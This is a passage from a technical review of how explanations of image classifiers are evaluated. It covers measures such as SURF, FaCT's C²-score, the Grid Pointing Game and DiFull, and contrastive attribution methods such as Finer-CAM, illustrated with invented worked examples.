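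They reject deletion because of two problems also known from attribution maps. There is no agreed way to delete one concept without affecting others, and the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Instead, they use a surrogate, a formula that predicts the logits from the explanation. An explanation is faithful if these predictions are close to the real logits.

Two earlier methods already came with surrogates. ICE, which splits activations into parts that can be added but never subtracted, rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept values and passes them to the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network, with about a million weights, to do the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja have three objections:

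- A surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the reasoning that a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Nobody can rebuild thousands of activations in their head.
- It should use everything in the explanation. Both surrogates ignore the importances, so an explanation with absurd importances would score just as well.
- It should be judged on all classes. The earlier measures looked only at the correct or predicted class.

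Their own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its importance and adds up the results. If $u_{i,k}$ is the value of class $i$'s $k$-th concept in an image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the predicted logit is

$$\hat S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k}$$

This form comes from the network's last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations $z$, plus a constant. With $f_i$ as the list of weights for class $i$ and $\|f_i\|$ as its length,

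$$S_i = f_i \cdot z = \|f_i\| \left(\frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}\cdot z\right)$$

The last layer can therefore count as a concept explanation, with one concept per class. The concept for class $i$ has direction $f_i/\|f_i\|$ and importance $\|f_i\|$.

SURF reports two measures of error. The logit error is the average absolute difference between real and predicted logits over all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the softmax probabilities of the two sets of logits, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because the softmax hides errors on unlikely classes, while an average over all the logits gives little weight to the predicted class.

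### Sensible concepts that give the wrong answer

The invented sports car network can be rewritten in this form. Suppose the photograph has a value of 2 for wheels, 2 for bodywork and 1 for roof. The network's "sports car" weights for these concepts are 2.5, 2 and 3, so the logit is $5 + 4 + 3 = 12$, as before. Its "convertible" weights are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, so that logit is $5 + 5 + 1 = 11$.

Suppose an explanation correctly lists all three concepts for both classes and uses TCAV scores as their importances. In a layer where the logit is a weighted sum, its slope along a concept is the same on every image, so a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. All the weights here are positive, so every concept gets a 1. Each predicted logit is then $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$, so the explanation doesn't distinguish the two classes.

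| Explanation | "Sports car" | "Convertible" | Probability of "sports car" | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 12 | 11 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| All concepts, importance 1 each | 5 | 5 | 50% | 6.5 | 0.23 |
| All concepts, correct weights halved | 6 | 5.5 | 62% | 5.75 | 0.11 |
| Correct weights, wheels left out | 7 | 6 | 73% | 5 | 0 |
| Correct weights, roof only | 3 | 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 0.15 |

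The explanation with halved weights gets the predicted class right, so checking only the predicted class would miss the error. Leaving out the wheels makes both logits wrong by 5 points but doesn't change the probabilities, because the wheels add the same amount to both logits. The explanation with only the roof has the largest logit error, although the roof is the feature that distinguishes the classes.

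### Making an explanation worse on purpose

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect one consisted of the last layer's own weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concept directions as well. Each step should make the score worse. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on Caltech-101, a collection with 101 classes. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

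| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, original training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate could not detect the random importances because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did badly on the perfect explanation and well on the random one. This is a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence than the result for ICE because it may be due more to how the extra network was trained than to the idea behind it.

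SURF passed, as expected, since it has the same form as the perfect explanation. Its probability error was already close to its worst value when only the importances were random, so it does little to distinguish bad explanations from even worse ones. In that condition the surrogate still predicted the network's class for 97.5% of images, so agreement on the predicted class was almost useless as a measure.

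An explanation can get a perfect SURF score without isolating features. The perfect explanation uses a single direction per class, which reproduces every logit exactly but can mix several features. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF should be paired with an analysis of interpretability.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja gave each method five concepts per class and tested it on new Caltech-101 images. The last row comes from the random explanations in the sanity check.

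| Method | How it finds concepts | Same class as the network | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main directions of variation | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | Additive parts, split again into smaller ones | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ICE | Additive parts | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
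| HU-MCD | The same, from image segments | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features shared by all classes | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| Random explanation | – | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

CRAFT usually led to the right class, but its probabilities were about as wrong as those of a random explanation. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the total probability on the wrong classes. Its average logit error was 1.04, about the gap between the logits for "sports car" and "convertible" in the invented network, so errors of that size could reverse a close decision.

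The results varied with the network. On VGG11, the sparse autoencoder's probability error rose to 0.567, and its predicted class matched the network's for only 62.4% of images. On a vision transformer trained to estimate people's ages, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods do badly because they learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. Car concepts learned only from images of cars may not produce sensible values on a photograph of a pelican, but SURF requires the "car" logit for that photograph too. This would explain why methods often got the top class right and the rest wrong.

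Some of the failures may instead be due to how the importances were calculated. Those for ICE came from TCAV, and those for CRAFT from Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output is due to a concept. Neither number was designed to be a coefficient in a sum. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the last layer's weights, which are the coefficients that SURF needs. The comparison is therefore partly between kinds of importance score as well as between sets of concepts. It would have helped to also run ICE and CRAFT with coefficients fitted to their concepts. Still, a reader who sees 0.9 next to "wheel" and 0.3 next to "roof" will probably take them for shares of the score, which would be a mistake for ICE and CRAFT.

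The concept counts aren't quite equal either, because one MCD concept can contain many directions and all 101 classes share the autoencoder's 505 features.

As the number of concepts grew, ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP barely improved or got worse on at least one of the errors, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja propose using that levelling-off point to choose the number of concepts.

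### A network that has to use its concepts

Another approach is to build the network so that the calculation is exact. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. This discards anything the concepts fail to capture, so the logits depend only on the concepts.

B-cos layers make it possible to trace each concept's share. Such a layer has no added constants, and it scales its weights by how well they align with the input $x$. Its output is therefore $\tilde W(x)\,x$, a weighted sum whose weights change from image to image. A stack of these layers is again a weighted sum, with the product of the matrices as its weights. For a given image, the logit of class $c$ is then an exact sum over concepts,

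$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_p \tilde w^{\,c}_{p,k}\,u_{p,k}$$

where $u_{p,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$. The inner sum is the concept's contribution. The same reasoning in the other direction divides a concept's activation exactly among the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, for instance, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

All classes share the same concepts, so these concepts can help explain a mistake. The network classified one basketball photograph as volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both classes. CRAFT learns separate concepts for each class. On the same photograph, it produced one "floor" concept for basketball and another for volleyball, with nothing to connect them.

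Credit for a logit can be divided among concepts in more than one way and still add up exactly. Suppose a logit is the product of a wheel activation of 2 and a roof activation of 3, which is 6. With a weight of 3 on the wheel and 0 on the roof, the wheel gets all the credit. With weights of 1.5 and 1, each concept gets 3. Both divisions add up to 6, and the network's design determines which one the explanation reports. The choice of autoencoder also affects the explanation. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders with different numbers of active features on the same layer, a score for how well the features matched was 0.76 in an early block and 0.70 in a late one. Different sets of concepts can thus each add up exactly to the logits of their own version of the network.

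Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test on 50 ImageNet classes, with eight images each. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in order of gradient or Sobol index. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with up to 16,384 concepts, the team could run only 4 rounds of sampling instead of CRAFT's usual 32. In early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active on every image and probably represent an average activation. When the team kept those concepts, ordering by contribution still worked best, but the sharp drop disappeared.

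Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 percentage points for every network and layer in the main comparison. This drop is relative to the original B-cos networks, so it excludes any accuracy lost by choosing B-cos over an ordinary network.

### Does a concept look the same everywhere?

A contribution is only useful if the reader can tell what the concept is. *FaCT* introduces the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. Like the MonoSemanticity score, it compares images with the help of a second network, in this case DINOv2. But it compares only the regions that activate the concept. For each image $I$, it averages DINOv2's features over the picture, with the most weight on the pixels that contribute most to the concept. The result is an embedding $e_{k,I}$ of the region. The concept's consistency is

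$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} A_{k,I}\,A_{k,J}\,\cos(e_{k,I},\, e_{k,J})$$

where $A_{k,I}$ is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image $I$. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a fake concept with random maps.

Comparing regions should help with concepts such as stripes, which appear in photographs that otherwise have little in common. Subtracting the random concept's consistency corrects for the resemblance between photographs of the same class. Random maps have a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. Without the correction, a method that learns separate concepts for each class would score 0.40 even if those concepts were random.

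In a late layer of ResNet-50, the C²-score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the single units of the B-cos network. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT. The score shares two weaknesses with other measures. It covers only the 5% of images that activate a concept most, so it can miss a second meaning that appears at lower activations, and it depends on the choice of DINOv2 for the comparison. The formula also slightly penalises rare concepts. Because it leaves out the pairing of each image with itself, a concept equally active on only five images can't score above 0.8, even if the five regions are identical.

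In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. The sample had 200 concepts from FaCT and 60 single units, and the volunteers found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the single units. Each volunteer saw some of FaCT's concepts with maps of the responsible pixels and others without. The maps raised ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and by as much as 3 points for a concept that responded to backgrounds.

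The evidence for the maps is less convincing than the evidence from the comparison with single units. *FaCT* plots the maps' effect for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without them, and concepts selected for a low rating tend to score higher the second time by chance alone. The 38 people were divided into ten groups, so only about four rated each version.

### Testing the tests

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, proposed judging measures of concepts by their reliability and validity, as psychologists judge questionnaires. A reliable measure gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it, applies it to a different part of the data or, if it involves human judgement, asks another rater. They required a reliability of at least 0.9 when the measure was repeated or applied to different data.

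A valid measure measures what it is meant to measure. Its scores should agree with an accepted standard, such as human ratings, where one exists (concurrent validity). They should also agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different properties (divergent validity).

Li and colleagues worked with small language models, mainly the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, and say that their approach extends to images. They scored 200 concepts and eliminated four measures as unreliable. One of these measures had a language model describe a concept and then predict the concept's activations from the description. Its results changed too much when the test was repeated.

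The remaining measures of faithfulness all alter a concept inside the model and record the effect on the output. The correlations between these measures averaged only about 0.5. Measures that altered the concept in the same way agreed most. The effects of deleting a concept and of nudging it slightly had a correlation of 0.60 when both were measured on the predicted word, but the nudge's effect on that word had a correlation of 0.13 with deletion's effect on the training loss. Faithfulness and readability were nearly unrelated, with correlations between 0 and 0.3, so a concept that people find easy to understand is not much more likely to affect the output.

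By these standards, the evidence for the image measures is incomplete. The sanity check for SURF is a test of validity, because it compares explanations of known quality. The C²-score has some concurrent validity, since its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 volunteers, and above 0.7 for 20 of them. Convergent validity is more doubtful. The two SURF errors rank the seven methods similarly on ResNet-50, where their rank correlation works out at 0.89, but for the six methods compared on VGG11 it is only 0.37. ICE, for example, has the worst logit error on VGG11 but the second-best probability error. Kumar and Ahuja chose two errors because each misses something, so some disagreement is expected, but it makes a method's apparent faithfulness depend on which error is used.

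### Is this too much to ask of a short explanation?

Reproducing every logit is a demanding standard for an explanation with five concepts per class, but it can be defended because people will use the numbers they are given. If summing the concepts' importances gives a different class from the one the network predicts, or the same class with the wrong confidence, the reader learns something false about the network. Correct logits would also guarantee correct differences between logits, which class distinction requires.

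The first objection to judging concepts by how well they rebuild all the logits is that readers would need too many of them. For Caltech-101, they would need the concepts for 101 classes, or 505 in all. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people already missed many of the concepts in an image when they had to check 32. Someone who wants to know why a car was classified as a "sports car" gets one short list and has no use for the "pelican" logit. Yet a large error on that logit counts against the explanation in SURF, even if everything on the list is correct.

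An explanation can also omit concepts deliberately. One that explains why the network chose "sports car" and not "convertible" can reasonably omit the wheels, which in the worked example added 5 points of logit error without changing the probabilities. It is better to test such an explanation by whether it reproduces the difference between the two logits. An explanation of a single logit should include the share of the logit that its concepts cover. This share is easy to calculate in FaCT because the contributions add up exactly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that 80% of the positive contribution to a logit comes from far fewer concepts than are active in the image, so a reader could look at only those concepts and still know how much is missing.

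SURF is also too lenient because it covers only the last layer, where each logit is a simple sum and the network's own weights get a perfect score. The network recognises a wheel or a roof mostly in earlier layers, so an explanation can reproduce every logit without describing how that recognition happens. Kumar and Ahuja leave the extension to earlier layers for future work, because the relation between concepts and logits is no longer linear there.

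## Whether an attribution map follows the class it is asked about (image grids)

At a minimum, class distinction requires an attribution map to change when the target class changes. For a photograph of a pelican next to a sports car, the map for "pelican" should look different from the map for "sports car". A method that fails this test can't explain why a classifier chose one class over another, and several widely used methods fail it.

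### Maps that hardly change

Researchers test a method by computing maps of the same image for two classes and measuring how similar the maps are. Dembinsky and colleagues list only five publications that introduced such a test. Similarity measures include the distance between the maps, their rank correlation and SSIM, which scores how closely two images match in local structure.

In 2018, Nie and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and the similar deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus give sharper pictures than the plain gradient but depend much less on the class. Both methods set negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the logit to the pixels. They showed mathematically that this step, together with the local connections of a convolutional network, makes the methods partly redraw the input image regardless of the network's output. This would explain why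 Selvaraju and colleagues got almost the same map for the cat and the dog with guided backpropagation.

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues extended the finding to many other methods that replace the gradient with another rule. One large family is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class's logit backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. For every method that Sixt and colleagues analysed except DeepLIFT, the maps hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. Such maps are also largely independent of the class, because the class enters the calculation only at the last layer.

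The cause is easiest to see in rules that pass on only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its credit to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that lower layer. One class starts with all its credit on the left unit, and another starts with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | First class (left, right) | Second class (left, right) |
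|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 30%, 70% |
| 2 | 58%, 42% | 42%, 58% |
| 5 | 50.5%, 49.5% | 49.5%, 50.5% |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to 40% of what it was, and VGG16 has 16 layers. In general, the product of many matrices of positive numbers comes close to rank one, so the final map has nearly the same pattern wherever the credit started. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% to the unit below it and −50% to the other, the shares would still add up to 100%, but the difference between the classes would double at every layer.

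*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that the problem persists. After it randomised all the weights of a vision transformer, the maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. It also traced the routes that the credit took through the network and found that they had changed almost completely. The maps lost this difference because they record only where the credit ends up.

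Dembinsky and colleagues classify comparisons between classes as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness. Comparing two maps can't show that either is correct, since two maps of random noise would also differ. A stricter test requires knowing which parts of the image the map should highlight.

### Four pictures in one grid

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced such a test in 2021, the Grid Pointing Game. It joins four images of different classes into a 2×2 grid, runs the network on the whole grid and computes a map for each of the four classes. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, give the score for image $x_i$ as the share of positive attribution that falls inside its cell:

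$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A map with all its positive attribution in the correct cell scores 1, and a map that spreads its positive attribution evenly scores 0.25.

In an invented example, method A gives a different map for each class, and method B gives the same map for every class. The numbers are the positive credit in each cell.

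| Cell | Method A, map for "pelican" | Method B, map for any class |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 1 | 4 |
| Pelican | 6 | 3 |
| Chainsaw | 2 | 2 |
| Park bench | 1 | 1 |
| Score for "pelican" | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

Method B scores 0.3 on "pelican", 0.4 on "sports car", 0.2 on "chainsaw" and 0.1 on "park bench", so its average is 0.25, which is chance level. Every method that ignores the class gets this average, because it produces the same map for all four classes and the map's four shares add up to 1. Pure noise also averages 0.25, so you can't tell from a chance-level average whether a method ignores the class or produces noise.

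The right answer in this game is the whole cell, not the outline of the object. If a network recognises a drake by the water, a map that highlights the water isn't penalised, though it would score badly against human marks. But the score doesn't depend on how the highlighting is distributed within a cell, so the game can't test feature isolation. A map that covered the pelican's cell evenly, sky included, would get a perfect score.

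### Two dogs in one grid

The game assumes that all the evidence for a class is in one cell. To make this likely, Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. But they also show a grid where the assumption fails. Two dogs of different breeds are in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog affects the logit for the first dog's breed. The network applies its convolutional layers to the whole grid and then averages the class scores from all positions, so features that the two breeds share can add to the logit from either corner.

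On this grid, the occlusion method credited both dogs. Occlusion covers one small patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. The Grid Pointing Game counts the credit for the second dog as an error, but that credit is probably correct, because covering the second dog changed the output.

If all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally likely, about 7% of grids contain at least two dog breeds, and there are many other groups of similar classes. Rao and colleagues inspected the lowest-scoring maps and found that Grad-CAM had often assigned attribution to other cells with features that fitted the class. The network may have used those features, so a good method may fall short of a perfect score partly because of how the network behaves.

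### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues then changed the network so that they could be certain which credit was wrong. In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") test, the convolutional layers process the four images separately, and each image has its own copy of the classifier that turns feature maps into logits. The "pelican" logit comes from the copy for the pelican's cell. The other cells cannot affect this logit, so any credit they receive is wrong.

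Blanking out the other cells would not give the same guarantee. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended version of the paper, points out that the shape and position of a blank patch can still influence the output. DiPart, a less strict version of the test, keeps the separate classifiers but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so pixels near a border can still affect the neighbouring cell. Its results were very similar to those of DiFull.

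In both tests, the bottom right image has the same class as the top left one. A method that highlights everything typical of a class, whether or not it affected the logit, will highlight both images.

The original experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 attributions per method for each test. On the ordinary grid, the gradient methods did poorly at the pixel level, where positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. The same methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, but this result is easy to get because the gradient of a logit is exactly zero for a pixel that can't affect it. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected cell changes nothing. RISE did badly in every test because its random masks often reveal pixels from several cells at once, and these pixels then share the credit.

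Guided backpropagation was among the methods with nearly perfect scores, although its maps hardly depend on the class. In DiFull, asking about another class means using another copy of the classifier, connected to another cell, so the credit moves to the right cell even if the method ignores the class. DiFull is therefore a poor test of whether a map follows the class, though it strictly tests whether the map respects the network's connections.

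Grad-CAM credited both copies of the repeated class. Averaging each feature map's gradient over the whole grid discards the information about which cell the logit depends on. An invented feature map that responds to pelicans shows the effect, with one number per cell:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican, top left | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
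| Chainsaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park bench | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pelican, bottom right | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score for the top left cell | | | 1 | 0.45 |

Grad-CAM applies the average gradient of 0.2 everywhere, so it gives the disconnected pelican as much credit as the connected one. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, does not have this problem.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. An ordinary ResNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the logits, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position, and averaging it loses no information. DiFull makes the gradients unequal by cutting connections that the real network has. In an unmodified ResNet, the second pelican would add to the logit, and Grad-CAM would be correct to highlight it.

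Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can detect only attribution to cells that could not have influenced the output. Nobody knows the correct attribution within the cell that does count, so a gradient map that is pure noise within the pelican's cell would still pass.

### The same layer for every method

On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM applied at its usual layer, the last convolutional one, does much better than gradient methods applied at the pixels. Rao and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because Grad-CAM then explains only the small part of the network above that layer, whereas Integrated Gradients normally explains the whole network. They therefore applied all the methods at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

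Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last layer, and Grad-CAM did very poorly when applied at the pixels. Most of the apparent gap between these methods therefore came from the layer at which they were applied. The extended version found the same trends in deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. It also added LRP, which could outperform all the other methods, but only with rules and settings carefully chosen for the network.

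A good score is also easier to get at the last layer. Each position there draws on a large patch of the image, which can extend into the next cell. If the network used pixels from that cell, a last-layer map would still assign the credit to the position rather than to those pixels, so the score would not reflect the error.

Pixel-level maps have a further disadvantage because the score leaves out negative credit. Suppose Integrated Gradients gives the pelican's cell 50 points of positive credit and −40 of negative credit, and gives every other cell 45 and −45. The score is 50/185, or 0.27, which is barely above chance. If positive and negative credit were first added together within each cell, the pelican's cell would have 10 points and the others 0, so the score would be 1.

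Rao and colleagues got a similar effect by blurring the maps. On VGG11, after a blur with a filter 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the pixels outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they agreed more about which grids were difficult. In one grid, the unblurred gradient-times-input map credited both a dog and a wolf, while the blurred map correctly gave positive credit only to the dog.

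Blurring also improved scores in the remove-and-retrain tests, where Song and colleagues took the improvement as evidence against the tests. Blurring is easier to justify here, because the signed map already contained the totals that the score left out. Although the blurred map follows the class better, it isolates features less well, because each cell is only 224 pixels wide and such a wide blur merges the pelican's beak with its wings and the water.

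The blur improved the score of the gradient multiplied by the input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, which recentres activations between layers and can thereby flip the signs of their contributions. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, the improvement disappeared.

### The grid test on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran the Grid Pointing Game on vision transformers, using 500 grids. DAVE is their own attribution method. LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are earlier methods designed for transformers, the last two based on LRP. ViT-B and DeiT-III-B learned from labelled images. DINO-B learned from unlabelled images, and Wróbel and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of it. The last column uses ordinary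 photographs instead of grids and gives the share of positive credit inside the human-drawn box around the object.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-III-B | Grid, DINO-B | Object box, DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| LeGrad | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
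| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Chefer-LRP | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DAVE | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The general-purpose gradient methods are again close to chance at the pixels. More surprisingly, LeGrad on DINO-B has the second-highest share of credit inside the object's box but the lowest grid score, 0.29. It finds objects well but hardly distinguishes the one it is asked about from the other three. A test on photographs of single objects can't detect this, because any map that highlights the main object will score well.

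DAVE uses the fact that each transformer layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $L(x)$ that depends on $x$. The derivative of $L(x)\,x$ is the sum of $L(x)$, which describes what the layer does to this input, and a term that describes how the matrix would change if the input changed. DAVE drops the second term, which tends to be unstable. It then averages the result over 50 copies of the image with small rotations, shifts and added noise, some of them mirrored, and multiplies the average by the image. Averaging alone can't explain the good scores, because SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies and stays near 0.3.

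On DeiT-III-B, DAVE scores 12 percentage points higher than the next best method. On ViT-B and DINO-B, its lead is less than 2 points, and the scores have no margins of error. The other methods used their default settings, which may have disadvantaged the two LRP methods, since LRP's results depended heavily on its settings in the tests on convolutional networks.

Transformers with the B-cos design did much better than ordinary ones. Their built-in maps scored 0.80, or 0.88 in a version that begins with convolutional layers. With DAVE, the scores were 0.84 and 0.88. The choice of network can therefore affect the score more than the choice of attribution method.

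All these scores come from the ordinary grid, not DiFull, so some of the attribution counted as misplaced may be correct. This could be a bigger problem for transformers than for convolutional networks, because a transformer can combine patches from different cells in its first layer.

### Ties and coarse maps

"Pointing game" is also the name of an older, simpler test that checks only whether the strongest point of a map falls on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* includes this test on a vision transformer, using 565 ImageNet pictures with exact object outlines. KernelSHAP, which hides random combinations of regions to estimate each region's contribution, had the highest score, 0.961.

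KernelSHAP divided each picture into 80 regions and gave every pixel in a region the same value. A region has about 627 pixels on average, and all the pixels in the strongest region tie for the highest value. The test counts a hit if any of them is on the object. A map would therefore score a hit even if only 30 of the 627 pixels were on the object, although a pixel picked at random from the region would be on it only 5% of the time. When one pixel was picked at random from the tied region, KernelSHAP scored below the paper's own method, which had scored 0.855. KernelSHAP also put a smaller share of its credit on the object, 0.565 compared with 0.644 for the best of the other existing methods.

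The grid version uses shares of credit, so ties can't inflate its scores. But coarse maps probably have an advantage there too, because each value combines the positive and negative evidence from all the pixels in a large region, much as a blur does.

A better location score can also come with lower faithfulness. The method from *Playing the Network Backward* has a setting that controls how strongly credit concentrates on the main routes through the network. Raising this setting from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share of credit on the object from 0.723 to 0.461, even though the network stayed the same. The version with the best location score was less faithful than AttnLRP in a deletion test, scoring 7.48 against 6.43 (lower is better).

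### Which other class to ask about

The direct test compares two maps of one photograph, and its result depends on the choice of the second class. Sixt and colleagues compared the predicted class with a random one, and other researchers have compared it with the least likely one. In *READ*, a paper on video classifiers, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) used the runner-up class in one set of results and a random class in another. They considered a lower correlation better when comparing with the runner-up, and a correlation closer to zero better when comparing with a random class.

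These comparisons differ greatly in difficulty. In the invented network for sports cars, the true contributions to each logit are known, so a perfect map would match them. "Convertible" is the runner-up. "Pelican" serves as the random class, and the curve of the roof adds one invented point to its logit.

| Part of the image | "Sports car" | "Convertible" | "Pelican" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 5 | 5 | 0 |
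| Bodywork | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Roof | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Racetrack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with "sports car" | – | 0.88 | 0 |

All three maps are perfect, yet the correlation is 0.88 in one comparison and 0 in the other. A lower correlation with the runner-up is therefore not always better, since a method could achieve it only by misreporting the wheels and bodywork that both classes share. A high correlation can be correct or a sign of failure, and we can tell which only by separately measuring what each logit depends on.

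With a random class, a high correlation is clearer evidence of failure, but a low one means little because the test seldom requires a hard distinction. For a photograph of a dog, a random other class is another breed only about 12% of the time. The Grid Pointing Game shares this weakness because its classes are usually unrelated. Putting a sports car and a convertible in the same grid would make the classes harder to distinguish, but would also recreate the problem of the two dogs, since the wheels in either cell could add to both logits.

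## Whether an explanation finds what separates similar classes

To show what separates two classes as similar as "sports car" and "convertible", an explanation has to exclude the features that raise the classifier's scores for both.

### Subtracting the rival's score

Suppose a network uses only two features to score class A, "sports car", and class B, "convertible":

$$S_A = 3\,\text{wheel} + 2\,\text{hard top} \qquad\qquad S_B = 3\,\text{wheel} - 1\,\text{hard top}$$

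An explanation of $S_A$ alone gives the wheels more weight than the hard top, although the wheels do nothing to separate the classes. Leino and colleagues avoided this with their comparative quantity, which subtracts the whole of the other class's output. A more flexible version subtracts only a share $s$ of it:

$$S_A - s\,S_B = (3 - 3s)\,\text{wheel} + (2 + s)\,\text{hard top}$$

| Share subtracted ($s$) | Weight of wheel | Weight of hard top |
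|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

At $s = 1$ the wheels' weight is 0. The hard top's weight is 3, higher than in either score, because a hard top adds 2 points to A and subtracts 1 from B. At $s = 2$ the wheels' weight would be −3 and the hard top's 4, so the wheels would wrongly appear to count against "sports car".

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives another reason to subtract. Its argument can be illustrated in this example by adding 10 to the weight of the wheels in every class's score. All the scores rise by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities and the predicted class don't change. But the explanation of $S_A$ alone changes from (3, 2) to (13, 2), while the explanation of the full difference is still (0, 3). The weights for a single class therefore depend partly on something that doesn't affect the decision.

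Gu, Yang and Tresp had already applied subtraction to layer-wise relevance propagation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary method gave the same map for both classes, whereas the contrastive version marked only the animal whose class was being explained. Separating these animals is easier than separating two kinds of car, because the animals are in different places in the photograph.

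### Finer-CAM

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies adjustable subtraction to class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. At the layer just before a linear classifier, Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the classifier's weight for it, up to a constant factor. Two classes with similar classifier weights therefore get nearly identical class activation maps. For example, Grad-CAM highlighted the blue body of both the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour.

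Finer-CAM replaces the weight $\alpha_k^c$ of feature map $A^k$ for class $c$ with a difference between the weights for $c$ and a similar class $d$. It then averages over $T$ similar classes:

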